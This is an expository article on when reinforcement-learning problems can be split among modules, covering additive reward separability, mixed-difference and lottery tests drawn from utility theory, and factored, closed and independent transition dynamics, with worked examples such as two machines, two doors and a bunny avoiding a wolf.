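# When Rewards and Dynamics Split: The Conditions for Decomposed Reinforcement Learning

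## Splitting a decision problem among learning modules

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. Decomposed reinforcement learning, often called "modular", divides such a problem among several smaller learners, each with its own reward and its own view of the world, and then combines their results. This can greatly reduce memory use and computing time, but it can also produce wrong answers because the parts of a real problem often affect one another. Whether the combined results solve the original problem depends on a few conditions on the reward, the dynamics, and the actions and information available to the learners.

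### Markov decision processes

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use the example of a system administrator who looks after a network of computers, such as a ring. The state is which machines work and which have failed. At each step she may reboot one machine or do nothing, and she earns money for every working machine. Any machine may fail at random, but failure is much more likely if a neighbouring machine is already down.

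A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Comparing two policies means comparing two streams of reward, and for that one needs a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. (One can also read the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that everything stops after the present step.) The value function of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given state onwards:

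$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states that follow $s$, and $\pi$ chooses every action.

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy $\pi$ would choose that action, and following $\pi$ from then on.

The sum has infinitely many terms, so in practice people work with the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For $V^*$, the best value that any policy can achieve, it reads

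$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\right]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the best action. The quantity in brackets is $Q^*(s,a)$, so choosing the action with the largest $Q^*$ value in each state gives an optimal policy. One way to find $V^*$ is to start from any guess and repeatedly apply the right-hand side. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. A learner that does not know the probabilities can do something similar from experience. After every step, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached.

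### Why people divide the problem

In its plain form, this method stores one number for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten values each give $10^{10}$ joint states, while ten learners that each handle one variable have 100 states in total. Joint actions multiply in the same way. If each variable has two actions of its own, the joint Q-table has about $10^{13}$ entries, while the ten local tables have 200 in total.

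The effect shows up even in toy problems. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a bunny on a 5-by-5 grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The positions of the bunny, food and wolf together make 15,625 states, but a learner that tracks only the bunny and either the food or the wolf has 625. *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* (Singh and Cohn) solves a nearly identical task by repeated Bellman updates. Each half alone took fewer than 5,000 updates, while the undivided problem took close to a million.

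Sometimes a robot has too little memory for an undivided learner. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) lists six popular small robots, and the best equipped has 192 KB of working memory. A robot that records whether something stands in each of the 24 cells around it faces $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, states. With one learner per cell and two states each, the total is 48. In the paper's simulations of robots collecting items, the divided learners performed about as well as a learner that had the full state. This is encouraging, but the simulated robots had only eight sensors with two readings each, which gives 256 joint states rather than millions.

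Problems are also split for reasons other than size. Singh and Cohn considered a workshop where new jobs keep arriving and each job alone already has a good solution, so starting from nothing each time would be wasteful. Ride-hailing companies learn from the records of individual drivers. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, cite DiDi and Lyft as firms whose award-winning dispatch systems approximate the value of a whole fleet by a sum of drivers' values. Terzolo and Sinha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, apply part of the idea to language-model agents. They split the reward for a long task among its subtasks before it enters the training update, whereas the usual methods use one number for the whole attempt. A single policy still handles all the subtasks.

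### Modules and the arbitrator

A module, also called a "subagent" or "advisor", is a learner with its own reward function and its own part of the state. (Shtossel and Kaminka's learners all receive the same reward, so they are modules only in a loose sense.) The parts of the state may overlap. In the bunny example, both modules' parts include the bunny's position. The arbitrator uses the modules' reports to choose the one action the agent executes. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), for example, each module reports a Q-value for every action, and the arbitrator picks the action whose Q-values have the largest sum.

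*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) distinguishes factored from modular decompositions. A factored decomposition describes the state by separate variables, as Guestrin and colleagues do with their machines, but one solver may still handle all of them together. A modular decomposition gives the parts their own value functions or policies, and the survey places Q-decomposition in this category. The survey also describes the parts of a decomposable system as approximately independent in the short term, with some influence on each other in the long run, though an exact result requires more than approximate independence.

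### The separation argument

The case for optimising each module by itself, and expecting the best result for the whole, has four premises.

1. The total reward is a sum of module rewards, each depending only on that module's own state and action. (This is additive reward separability.)
2. The joint transition probability is the product of one local transition probability per module. (The modules have independent dynamics.)
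3. The modules can take every combination of their actions.
4. The module states together cover every variable that anyone values and every variable that affects one of those.

Therefore modules that reach their own optimum separately are jointly optimal, and the optimal value of the whole is the sum of theirs.

With $s_i$ and $a_i$ for the state and action of module $i$, the premises about reward and dynamics are

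$$R(s,a)=\sum_i R_i(s_i,a_i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a)=\prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)$$

and the conclusion about value is $V^*(s)=\sum_i V_i^*(s_i)$, which one can prove by putting the sum into the Bellman equation.

Versions of this argument are common in the literature, usually as a brief remark before a harder problem. Singh and Cohn assume that payoffs add and transition probabilities multiply. If the actions can also be chosen freely, they write, the obvious solution is to "do what's optimal for each MDP". Chen and Peng call the case of independent agents trivial and ask how far one can get beyond it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study teams whose members each see only part of the state, a problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve in general. They point out that the problem splits into $n$ separate MDPs if the state divides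 into parts, transitions and observations are independent, the observations together reveal the whole state, and the reward is a sum of local rewards. The hard part is knowing whether a given problem satisfies the premises, since the conclusion follows easily from them.

These conditions are stricter than they look. *Locality Matters* (2021) notes that any reward can be written as a sum by giving all of it to one agent and zero to the rest. The reward premise is restrictive because each module's reward must depend only on that module's own state and action. The module rewards must also add up to the total that the designer intended, which fails if they are on different scales. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, a bunny that acted on summed Q-values settled at a lower score than before.

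The premise about dynamics requires that a module's next state depend only on its own current state and action, and that the random events affecting different modules be independent. Goldman and Zilberstein's definition makes both requirements explicit, because under it even knowing the other agent's next state does not change the probabilities of an agent's own next state.

When modules can choose their actions freely, the arbitrator has no conflicts to resolve, because each module contributes its own component $a_i$ of the joint action and no component restricts another. The bunny, however, has one body and can move in only one direction at a time, so it cannot carry out both of its modules' choices when food lies beside the wolf.

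Premise 4 is nearly redundant with premise 1 in the mathematics, because Singh and Cohn define the joint state as the combination of the module states, so nothing exists outside them. But in practice somebody has to write the rewards, and a perfectly additive reward can still omit a variable that people care about.

All modules also need the same discount factor. Singh and Cohn remark that the Bellman equation for the combined problem is undefined otherwise.

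### Two machines

For example, two machines, A and B, each earn a reward of 1 per step while up. After each step, a machine that is up fails permanently with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The discount factor is 0.9. Each machine has one module, whose state is "up" or "down".

All four premises hold. The total reward, which is 2, 1 or 0, is always the sum of what the two machines earn. Neither machine's chance of failing depends on the other. There are no choices to make yet, so none can conflict. And by stipulation, only the earnings matter here.

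A machine that is down is worth 0. For the value $v$ of a machine that is up, the Bellman equation gives

$$v = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26$$

One factor of 0.9 is the discount, and the other is the probability of surviving the step. Their product makes each further step of operation worth 0.81 times as much as the one before. By this argument, the pair is worth $2v$, or 10.53.

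The joint problem is small enough to check directly. Let $W$ be the value of the pair with both machines up. After one step both are still up with probability 0.81, exactly one is up with probability 0.18 (which leaves a value of $v$), and both are down with probability 0.01. So

$$W = 2 + 0.9\,(0.81\,W + 0.18\,v)$$

and the solution is again 10.53, or exactly $2v$. The failure of machine A costs 5.26 whether or not B is running, so A's module loses nothing by ignoring B.

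Suppose each module could also leave its machine idle for a step, earning nothing and running no risk of failure. Idling delays the machine's expected return by one step, so it is worth $0.9 \times 5.26 = 4.74$, less than the 5.26 from running. Each module therefore chooses to run. Running both machines is also the best joint choice, worth 10.53, compared with 10.00 for idling one for a step and 9.47 for idling both. The modules reach this choice separately, without tabulating the combinations.

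With two machines, the division saves no memory, since there are four joint states and two modules with two local states each. With ten such machines, there are 1,024 joint states and 20 local ones. The value with all ten machines up is 52.63, which one short equation still gives.

The reward premise fails when a reward depends on several modules at once, as with a contract that pays only while both machines run, or the interaction rewards between otherwise independent agents in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (2015). Independent dynamics fail when one module affects what happens next in another, as when a failed computer affects its neighbours in the administrator's network, or when two of Goldman and Zilberstein's rovers push the same obstacle from different sides. Freedom of action fails when modules share a limited resource,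 such as the administrator's single reboot per step. Coverage fails when the modules change something that matters but that none of them tracks, for instance if both machines leaked oil into a stream.

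## When a reward is a sum of independent parts

The reward premise of the separation argument requires the modules' rewards to have non-overlapping scopes, where a reward's scope is the set of state variables and actions it depends on. Without this requirement the claim would be empty, because any reward can be split by giving all of it to one module or, as Grimm and Singh (2019) point out in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, by giving each of $n$ modules the reward $R/n$. In both cases, at least one module still has to track everything the original reward depends on, so the split doesn't simplify the problem.

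### The mixed-difference test

Let $x$ stand for the state and action of one module, $y$ for the state and action of another, and $f(x,y)$ for the total reward. If $x$ can change from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and $y$ from $y_0$ to $y_1$, the mixed difference is

$$D = f(x_1,y_1)-f(x_1,y_0)-f(x_0,y_1)+f(x_0,y_0)$$

$D$ is the gain in the reward $f$ from changing $x$ when $y$ is at $y_1$, minus the gain from the same change when $y$ is at $y_0$. The reward is a sum $g(x)+h(y)$ exactly when $D$ is zero for every change in $x$ and every pair of values $y_0$ and $y_1$.

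In one direction the proof is just substitution. If $f(x,y)=g(x)+h(y)$, every term in $D$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For the other direction, suppose that $D$ is always zero. Choose any reference point $(x_0,y_0)$ and define

$$g(x)=f(x,y_0), \qquad h(y)=f(x_0,y)-f(x_0,y_0)$$

The mixed difference for the change from $x_0$ to $x$ and from $y_0$ to $y$ is zero, and rearranging it gives

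$$f(x,y)=f(x,y_0)+f(x_0,y)-f(x_0,y_0)=g(x)+h(y)$$

The proof only uses changes from one reference point, so checking every possible pair of changes is unnecessary. If two modules have ten state-action combinations each, the reward table has 100 entries, and checking 81 mixed differences is enough. If they are all zero, 19 numbers determine the whole table. With more than two modules, every pair of modules has to pass the test at every setting of the others.

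### Two doors

Suppose a building has two doors with one module each, and the reward is 1 if both doors are locked and 0 otherwise, because an intruder needs only one open door. The mixed difference is $1-0-0+0=1$ rather than 0, so the reward can't be written as a sum of separate rewards for each door.

One can still look for the closest sum. If all four states count equally and "closest" means the smallest total squared error, the result is:

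| Door A | Door B | True reward | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0 | −0.25 |
| locked | open | 0 | 0.25 |
| open | locked | 0 | 0.25 |
| locked | locked | 1 | 0.75 |

Each fitted value is the average reward for door A's state, plus the average for door B's state, minus the overall average of 0.25. The average is 0.5 for a locked door and 0 for an open one. Every fitted value is off by 0.25, and no other sum has a smaller largest error. Subtracting any sum from the true reward leaves the mixed difference at 1, so the four errors combine to 1 and at least one of them must be 0.25 or larger in size.

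In the fitted version, locking a door is always worth 0.5. In truth it is worth 1 if the other door is locked and nothing if the other door is open. Suppose each lock costs 0.4 to operate. When both doors work, modules that use the fitted rewards lock both, and this is the right choice, since $1-0.8=0.2$ is better than nothing. But if door B jams open, door A's module still locks its door for an apparent gain of 0.1, and the building pays 0.4 for no benefit. (Learners that fit a sum to the values of joint actions face the same arithmetic.)

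### How additivity fails

The two doors are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is in place, so the mixed difference is positive. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first appeared in 1995) gives an example with health and wealth. It uses utility, the decision theorist's measure of how good an outcome is, in place of reward. A person has a utility of 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy, and 0 when neither. Health is worth 2 without wealth and 4 with it, so the mixed difference is 2.

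When two actions are substitutes, the mixed difference is negative. If either of two pumps can keep a cellar dry, and a dry cellar gives a reward of 1, the mixed difference is $1-1-1+0=-1$. Two modules that each earn 1 for pumping will both pump, although the second pump adds nothing.

When a reward depends on a threshold, the mixed difference can be positive in some states and negative in others. Suppose a workshop with three machines earns 1 if at least two of them are running. Machines A and B are complements while machine C is down (the mixed difference is 1) and substitutes while C is running (it is −1). If C runs half the time, independently of the others, the average reward is exactly additive in A and B, so someone who tested them on data that didn't record C would wrongly conclude that they were separable. Pollutants that do damage only above a combined level are another threshold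 case.

A worst-case objective sets the reward by the state of the weakest part. For example, the reward might be the lower of two tank levels. If both tanks are at 2 and each can rise to 5, filling one gains nothing and filling both gains 3, so the mixed difference is 3. But if one tank can only be at 1 or 2 while the other is at 5 or 6, the mixed difference is zero because the fuller tank does not affect the reward. Such a reward can therefore pass the test everywhere a learner has collected data but fail it elsewhere.

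Designers may also care how a total is distributed. Suppose two clinics each receive 0 or 10 units of medicine, and the reward is the total minus the gap between them. The reward is 20 if both clinics receive medicine and 0 otherwise, so the mixed difference is 20.

A similar problem arises when the risk of the total matters, even if the total is a plain sum. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, compares two gambles on a person's income over two years. The first is equally likely to pay $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both years. The second is equally likely to pay $5,000 and then $100,000, or the reverse. The gambles have the same odds in each year and the same expected total of $105,000, but the first gamble's total is either $10,000 or $200,000, while the second's is certain. Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer the second. An additive utility cannot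 represent that preference, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated. He adds that indifference may be more reasonable when the attributes are of different kinds.

### What additivity requires of preferences

A designer who has preferences but no reward function yet needs to know whether any sum could represent those preferences. When outcomes are certain, the basic condition is preferential independence, which means that the preference between two outcomes does not depend on the attribute levels they share. Gerard Debreu's theorems on this question appear in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960). In Fishburn's account of them, independence is enough for a sum to exist if at least three attributes affect the preferences, the preferences are continuous, and each attribute varies over an unbroken range.

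With only two attributes, independence is too weak. Fishburn gives a counterexample in which one attribute takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the other takes 1, 3 and 5, and the utility is $x_1x_2+x_1^{x_2}$:

| | $x_2=1$ | $x_2=3$ | $x_2=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $x_1=2$ | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| $x_1=3$ | 6 | 36 | 258 |

More of either attribute is always better, so independence holds. Now suppose that some sum $u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)$ ranks the outcomes in the same order. The two outcomes with utility 4 must then have equal sums, and so must the two with utility 6:

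$$u_1(2)+u_2(1)=u_1(1)+u_2(3), \qquad u_1(1)+u_2(5)=u_1(3)+u_2(1)$$

Adding these equations and cancelling gives $u_1(2)+u_2(5)=u_1(3)+u_2(3)$. The outcomes $(2,5)$ and $(3,3)$ would then have to be equally good, but their utilities are 42 and 36, so no sum can reproduce even the ranking of the outcomes.

Debreu's theorem for two attributes therefore adds a condition that rules out such cases. Whenever two indifferences of this pattern hold, the indifference obtained by cancelling must also hold. With three attributes, this condition already follows from independence, because a change in the third attribute can offset a change in the other two.

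These theorems are of limited use for modules with finitely many states, because these lack the unbroken ranges that Debreu's theorem requires. Fishburn's theorem for finite sets uses a series of cancellation conditions, each involving more outcomes than the last, and no fixed number of outcomes is enough for all finite problems.

Ranking outcomes correctly is also not enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, note that taking logarithms turns a product of positive utilities into a sum. This preserves the ranking of certain outcomes but can reverse a choice between gambles. With the reward $xy$, the outcome $(3,3)$ gives 9, while an even chance of $(1,1)$ or $(5,5)$ gives 13 on average. After taking logarithms, the values are 2.20 and 1.61, so the learner would wrongly choose the certain outcome.

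The right conditions therefore concern gambles. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defines independence by indifference between certain pairs of gambles, and derives an additive utility without assuming continuity. His 1970 book shows that even-chance gambles are enough if all combinations of attribute levels are possible. For two attributes with a good and a bad level each, an even chance of both good or both bad must be exactly as attractive as an even chance of one good and one bad, whichever way round. In symbols, with 1 for good and 0 for bad,

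$$\tfrac12 f(1,1)+\tfrac12 f(0,0)=\tfrac12 f(1,0)+\tfrac12 f(0,1)$$

Multiplying by two and moving everything to one side gives $D=0$, so the lottery test and the mixed-difference test are the same. For the two doors, the gamble that opens both or neither is worth 0.5, while the gamble that always leaves exactly one door open is worth 0. For health and wealth, the corresponding gambles are worth 2.5 and 1.5.

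Bacchus and Grove's general condition, additive independence, requires two gambles to be equally good whenever they give the same probabilities to the levels of each attribute taken separately, however the attributes are correlated. It is easy to confuse this with utility independence, which only requires that preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever levels the others are fixed at. The health and wealth example satisfies utility independence, since at either level of wealth the person prefers whichever gamble gives the better chance of health. It fails additive independence because the strength of that preference changes with wealth. A module whose goals never change can therefore still have the wrong reward if the importance of those goals depends on what other modules do.

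Bacchus and Grove draw on Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook for the consequences of utility independence. If every subset of the attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility can be either a sum or a product plus a constant. With 1 for having an attribute and 0 for lacking it, the health and wealth utility is a product of this kind:

$$u(h,w)=(1+2h)(1+w)-1=2h+w+2hw$$

The last term is the interaction that a sum leaves out. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* treats the additive utility function as a special case of more general forms.

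The lottery test can also miss a failure when some combinations are impossible. Suppose two modules have three states each and only the pairs (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1) can occur. No four of these pairs form a rectangle, so there is no mixed difference to compute. But going round the six pairs with alternating signs gives

$$f(1,1)-f(1,2)+f(2,2)-f(2,3)+f(3,3)-f(3,1)$$

This is zero for every additive reward, so a reward of 1 for (1,1) and 0 for the other pairs cannot be additive. Fishburn's book includes an exercise on this kind of case. In a real system with many forbidden combinations, one would have to check such longer cycles too.

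### Overlapping scopes

Many useful rewards are sums of terms that share variables. In the bunny problem, the reward for eating depends on the positions of the bunny and the food, and the penalty for being caught depends on the positions of the bunny and the wolf. With $b$, $c$ and $w$ for the positions of bunny, food and wolf, this gives

$$R(b,c,w)=R_1(b,c)+R_2(b,w)$$

The test for this form is whether the mixed difference between food and wolf is zero for every fixed position of the bunny. Bacchus and Grove call this condition "conditional additive independence" and prove that a graph of a utility function's variables can represent all such independences. Two groups of variables are conditionally additively independent given a third exactly when the third group separates them in the graph.

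Generalised additive independence extends the idea to any list of overlapping scopes. It requires two gambles to be equally good whenever they give the same joint probabilities to the variables within each scope. Fishburn proved in 1970 that this condition is necessary and sufficient for utility to be a sum with one term per scope, again assuming that all combinations are possible.

When scopes overlap, additivity is easier to satisfy but less useful for separating the problem. The food and wolf modules have separate reward terms, but both depend on where the bunny goes, so a move chosen for one also affects the other. If every scope covers the whole state, every reward satisfies the condition, so the claim is trivial again.

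### Many splits of the same reward

Even if a reward is a sum of module rewards, those module rewards are not unique. When the modules' scopes share no variables, we can change the module rewards only by moving constants between them. Suppose $g(x)+h(y)=g'(x)+h'(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Then $g(x)-g'(x)=h'(y)-h(y)$. The left side does not depend on $y$ and the right side does not depend on $x$, so both sides are constant.

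With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to one module's reward at every step raises its value function by 10, and subtracting 1 from another's lowers that module's value function by 10. These changes don't affect the modules' choices if the process continues forever. But if a module could end its own task early, a constant bonus would favor continuing and a constant penalty would favor stopping.

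With overlapping scopes, any function of the shared variables can move from one term to another:

$$R_1(b,c)+R_2(b,w)=\big[R_1(b,c)+k(b)\big]+\big[R_2(b,w)-k(b)\big]$$

Fishburn works out this freedom for a chain of overlapping pairs of variables. It matters because it can change what each module would choose alone. Suppose the bunny can go left or right for one step. The food module earns 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the wolf module earns 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The total is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the best choice is right. If each module could choose for itself, they would earn 3 in total, but one bunny can't go both left and right.

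Moving a reward of 5 for being on the left from the wolf module to the food module leaves the totals at 1 and 2. The food module now earns 6 on the left and 0 on the right, while the wolf module earns −5 and 2. The sum of the separate optima rises from 3 to 8, and the food module's loss from going right rises from 1 to 6. A designer who wants to compare modules' values, or let the module with the most at stake decide, therefore has to justify the split as well as the total.

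Designers can choose how to divide the shared terms, but they cannot remove an interaction that the total reward requires. Bacchus and Grove show that if one way of writing a utility avoids one interaction, and another way avoids a different one, then some way avoids both.

### Sums over modules and sums over time

Reinforcement learning also adds rewards over time, and this is a separate assumption. The two-door reward can be paid at every step and added up over a year, although it is not a sum over doors. A company could instead pay two salespeople separate bonuses, each of which requires sales in two consecutive months. That total is a sum over people but not over months. (Fishburn's income gamble likewise concerns the same person in two different years.)

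Fishburn derives a discounted sum over time from three conditions on preferences. The first is additive independence applied to time, which means that preferences depend only on the probabilities for each period taken separately. The second is that preferences between gambles on a single period are the same in every period, so one utility function works for all periods, with a positive weight for each. The third is a form of stationarity, which makes the weights successive powers of a single number ($1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on). Fishburn considers these conditions doubtful in most situations.

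When a reward can't be split into a sum over time, the usual remedy is to add some history to the state, but this can prevent the reward from being split across modules. Suppose a firm earns 1 if module A packs a parcel today and module B sends it tomorrow. The value of sending depends on whether A packed the day before, so the total is not a sum of separate functions of each day's actions. If the state records whether the parcel is packed, tomorrow's reward depends only on tomorrow's state and action, as an MDP requires. But that reward now depends jointly on whether the parcel is packed, which A controls, and whether B sends it. The mixed difference between the two is 1, so the reward is not a sum of separate terms for A and B.

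### Learning a split from the reward

Grimm and Singh tried to learn a useful split automatically. Their goal was a set of rewards that an agent can obtain independently, so that pursuing one does not also collect the others. Let $\pi_j^*$ be the best policy for the learned reward $R_j$, and let $U_i^{\pi_j^*}$ be the expected discounted amount of $R_i$ that this policy collects. In its basic form, their method maximises

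$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i^*}-\sum_{i\neq j}U_i^{\pi_j^*}\right]$$

where the average runs over starting states. The left-hand sum favours policies that collect plenty of their own reward, and the right-hand sum penalises them for collecting each other's.

A neural network takes the state and produces one positive share per learned reward. Each learned reward is its share times the original reward, and the shares add up to 1, so the learned rewards always sum to the original. A separate Q-network learns a policy for each learned reward. The training procedure runs these policies from the same starting states, measures how much of each reward they collect, and adjusts the shares to increase $J$. This requires an environment that can be reset to a chosen state.

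The clearest experiment uses a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. On reaching a corner, the agent moves to a random square. With two learned rewards, each covered the corners in one half of the grid, and with four, each covered a single corner. But training could go wrong early. In one run all four corners ended up in a single learned reward, and in another three of them did. Grimm and Singh made such collapses less common by giving more weight to whichever learned reward was closest to becoming trivial. They also trained four splits and kept the highest-scoring one, so their results are better evidence of what the method can find than of how reliably it finds it.

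They then tested the method on the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, with two, three, five or eight learned rewards. A saturation score measured how concentrated each original reward was in a single learned reward, from 0 for equal shares to 1 when one learned reward received all of it. Average scores ranged from 0.940 to 0.995, and the learned rewards mostly occurred in different regions of the screen. The policies obtained more of the original reward than those from another method, Independently Controllable Factors, in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is a weak test because Independently Controllable Factors does not use the reward.

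A more informative experiment let a new learner choose among the learned policies instead of the game's basic actions. In Seaquest and Assault, it improved faster than an ordinary learner but levelled off at a lower score. When Grimm and Singh changed the games so that rewards were available only in part of the screen, it again learned faster and reached a competitive final score. The results for Pacman were less consistent.

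Independent obtainability differs from additive reward separability because each learned reward can still depend on the entire state. In the two-door problem, ignoring discounting and counting the reward once, an equal split gives $J=0$ because the best policy for either half also collects the other half. Giving the whole reward to one module can raise $J$ to 1 if the other module's policy leaves the doors open. The method would therefore favour a split in which one module's reward depends on both doors and the other module receives no reward.

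## When the dynamics split: sparse, closed and independent transitions

A module with its own reward can plan alone only if it can also predict its own future. Three relevant conditions on the dynamics are easy to confuse. In factored dynamics, each variable has only a few direct influences, which may lie in other modules. In closed marginal dynamics, a module's own state and action are enough to predict its next state. Independent dynamics, which the separation argument assumes, also require that chance events in different modules be unrelated. Independent dynamics are always closed, and closed dynamics are factored if each module has only a few variables, but neither implication holds in reverse.

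### Factored dynamics

Dynamics are factored if, for every variable $i$,

$$P(s_i' \mid s,a)=P_i(s_i' \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the current values of the variable's parents, the few state variables and actions that directly affect it. A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram of these influences. It has one column of nodes for the current variables and actions, another for the variables one step later, and an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, draw an arrow whenever there is at least one situation in which changing the parent alone would change the variable's next value. The arrows show direct effects only. If A affects B and B affects C, there is no arrow from A to C, although a change in A can reach C after two steps.

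A transition model takes much less memory when each variable depends on only a few others. Suppose ten computers form a ring, and each one's chance of being up at the next step depends on its own status, the status of one neighbour, and whether the administrator reboots it. Each computer then has eight combinations, so 80 probabilities describe the whole ring. A table of joint transitions would need 1,023 probabilities for each of 1,024 states and 11 actions, or about 11.5 million. But the computers are still not separate problems, since one failure can make the next more likely all the way round the ring.

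The formula above covers one variable at a time. To get joint probabilities, Pitis and colleagues assume that the random disturbances to different variables are independent, so the joint probability is the product of the $P_i$. If this assumption fails, the diagram needs an arrow between two next-step variables or an extra node for their common cause.

### Closed and independent dynamics

Now let $s_i$ be the whole state of module $i$. The dynamics are closed if, for every module,

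$$P(s_i' \mid s,a)=P_i(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)$$

The dynamics are independent if the joint transition probability is the product $\prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)$, as the separation argument requires. Independent dynamics are also closed, because summing this product over the next states of all the other modules leaves only $P_i$, since each of the other factors sums to 1.

A shared coin flip shows why the reverse is false. In the earlier example, machines A and B each failed with probability 0.1 per step, independently. Suppose instead that a power surge occurs with probability 0.1 per step and destroys every machine that is up. Each machine's chance of failing is still 0.1, whatever the state of the other, so the dynamics are closed. But the joint outcomes are different:

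| After one step, starting with both up | Separate failures | Shared surge |
|---|---|---|
| both up | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| exactly one up | 0.18 | 0 |
| both down | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The pair is still worth 10.53, because closed dynamics are enough to make the value separable here. The correlation matters only for rewards that depend on both machines. For example, a contract that pays 1 per step while both are up is worth $1/(1-0.9\times0.81)=3.69$ with separate failures and $1/(1-0.9\times0.9)=5.26$ with the shared surge.

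Dynamics can be factored without being closed. Suppose a fan on machine A cools machine B, so B fails with probability 0.1 while A is up and 0.5 once A is down. B has two parents and A has one, so the dynamics are factored. They are not closed, because a module that tracks only B does not have enough information to determine whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.5.

### One-way influence

In the fan example, B does not affect machine A, so A's module can predict its own machine perfectly, but it can still make the wrong choice. Suppose A may idle for a step, as in the earlier example, and that its fan keeps turning while it idles. B always runs and earns 10 per step. If A runs throughout, A is worth 5.26 and B 42.33, for a total of 47.60. If A idles until B fails and only then starts to run, A is worth 2.49 and B 52.63, for a total of 55.12. By itself, A's module would still run its machine from the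 start, because its reward excludes B's earnings and idling only delays A's own.

This problem does not arise when nobody controls the variable that exerts the influence. An exogenous variable, such as the weather, affects the agent's part of the world, but neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affect it in return. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, write $x$ for the exogenous part of the state and $e$ for the rest, and require

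$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a)=P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e,x,a)$$

Their example is a cellular network whose operator wants as few customers as possible to have low bandwidth. Demand varies with news, traffic accidents and special events, which the operator can't influence.

If the reward is also a sum $R_{exo}(x)+R_{end}(e,x,a)$, the optimal value splits into $V_{exo}(x)+V_{end}(e,x)$. The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the value with $h-1$ steps left is such a sum. With $h$ steps left, the agent maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The terms $R_{exo}(x)$ and $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{exo}(x')]$ are the same for every action, so they come out of the maximum, leaving the Bellman equation for $V_{end}$. A policy that is optimal for the endogenous reward $R_{end}$ is therefore optimal for the whole problem.

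The split does not make the state smaller, because $V_{end}$ still depends on $x$. (Rain may change which action is best.) What it can remove is noise. Dietterich and colleagues use a bound on the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value, and this bound is proportional to the variance of the total reward. Dropping the exogenous reward lowers the bound exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_{exo}) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_{exo},B_{end})$$

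where $B_{exo}$ and $B_{end}$ are the discounted totals of the two rewards over a run. If their variances are 9 and 1 and they are uncorrelated, the bound falls to a tenth. But if the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the two totals partly cancel and their sum has a variance of only 2. Dropping the exogenous reward then doubles the bound. In the paper's experiments the split gave large speedups on some problems and none on others.

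*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) uses a stricter model, $P(e' \mid e,a)\,P(x' \mid x)$, in which the exogenous part $x$ does not affect the controlled part $e$ either. If the reward also doesn't depend on $x$, a learner can leave $x$ out of its state.

When the weather drives several modules, each can keep a copy of it in its own state. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, do this for teams of agents. With $s_0$ for external features such as weather or time, their condition is

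$$P(s' \mid s,a)=P_0(s_0' \mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(s_i' \mid s_i,s_0,a_i,s_0')$$

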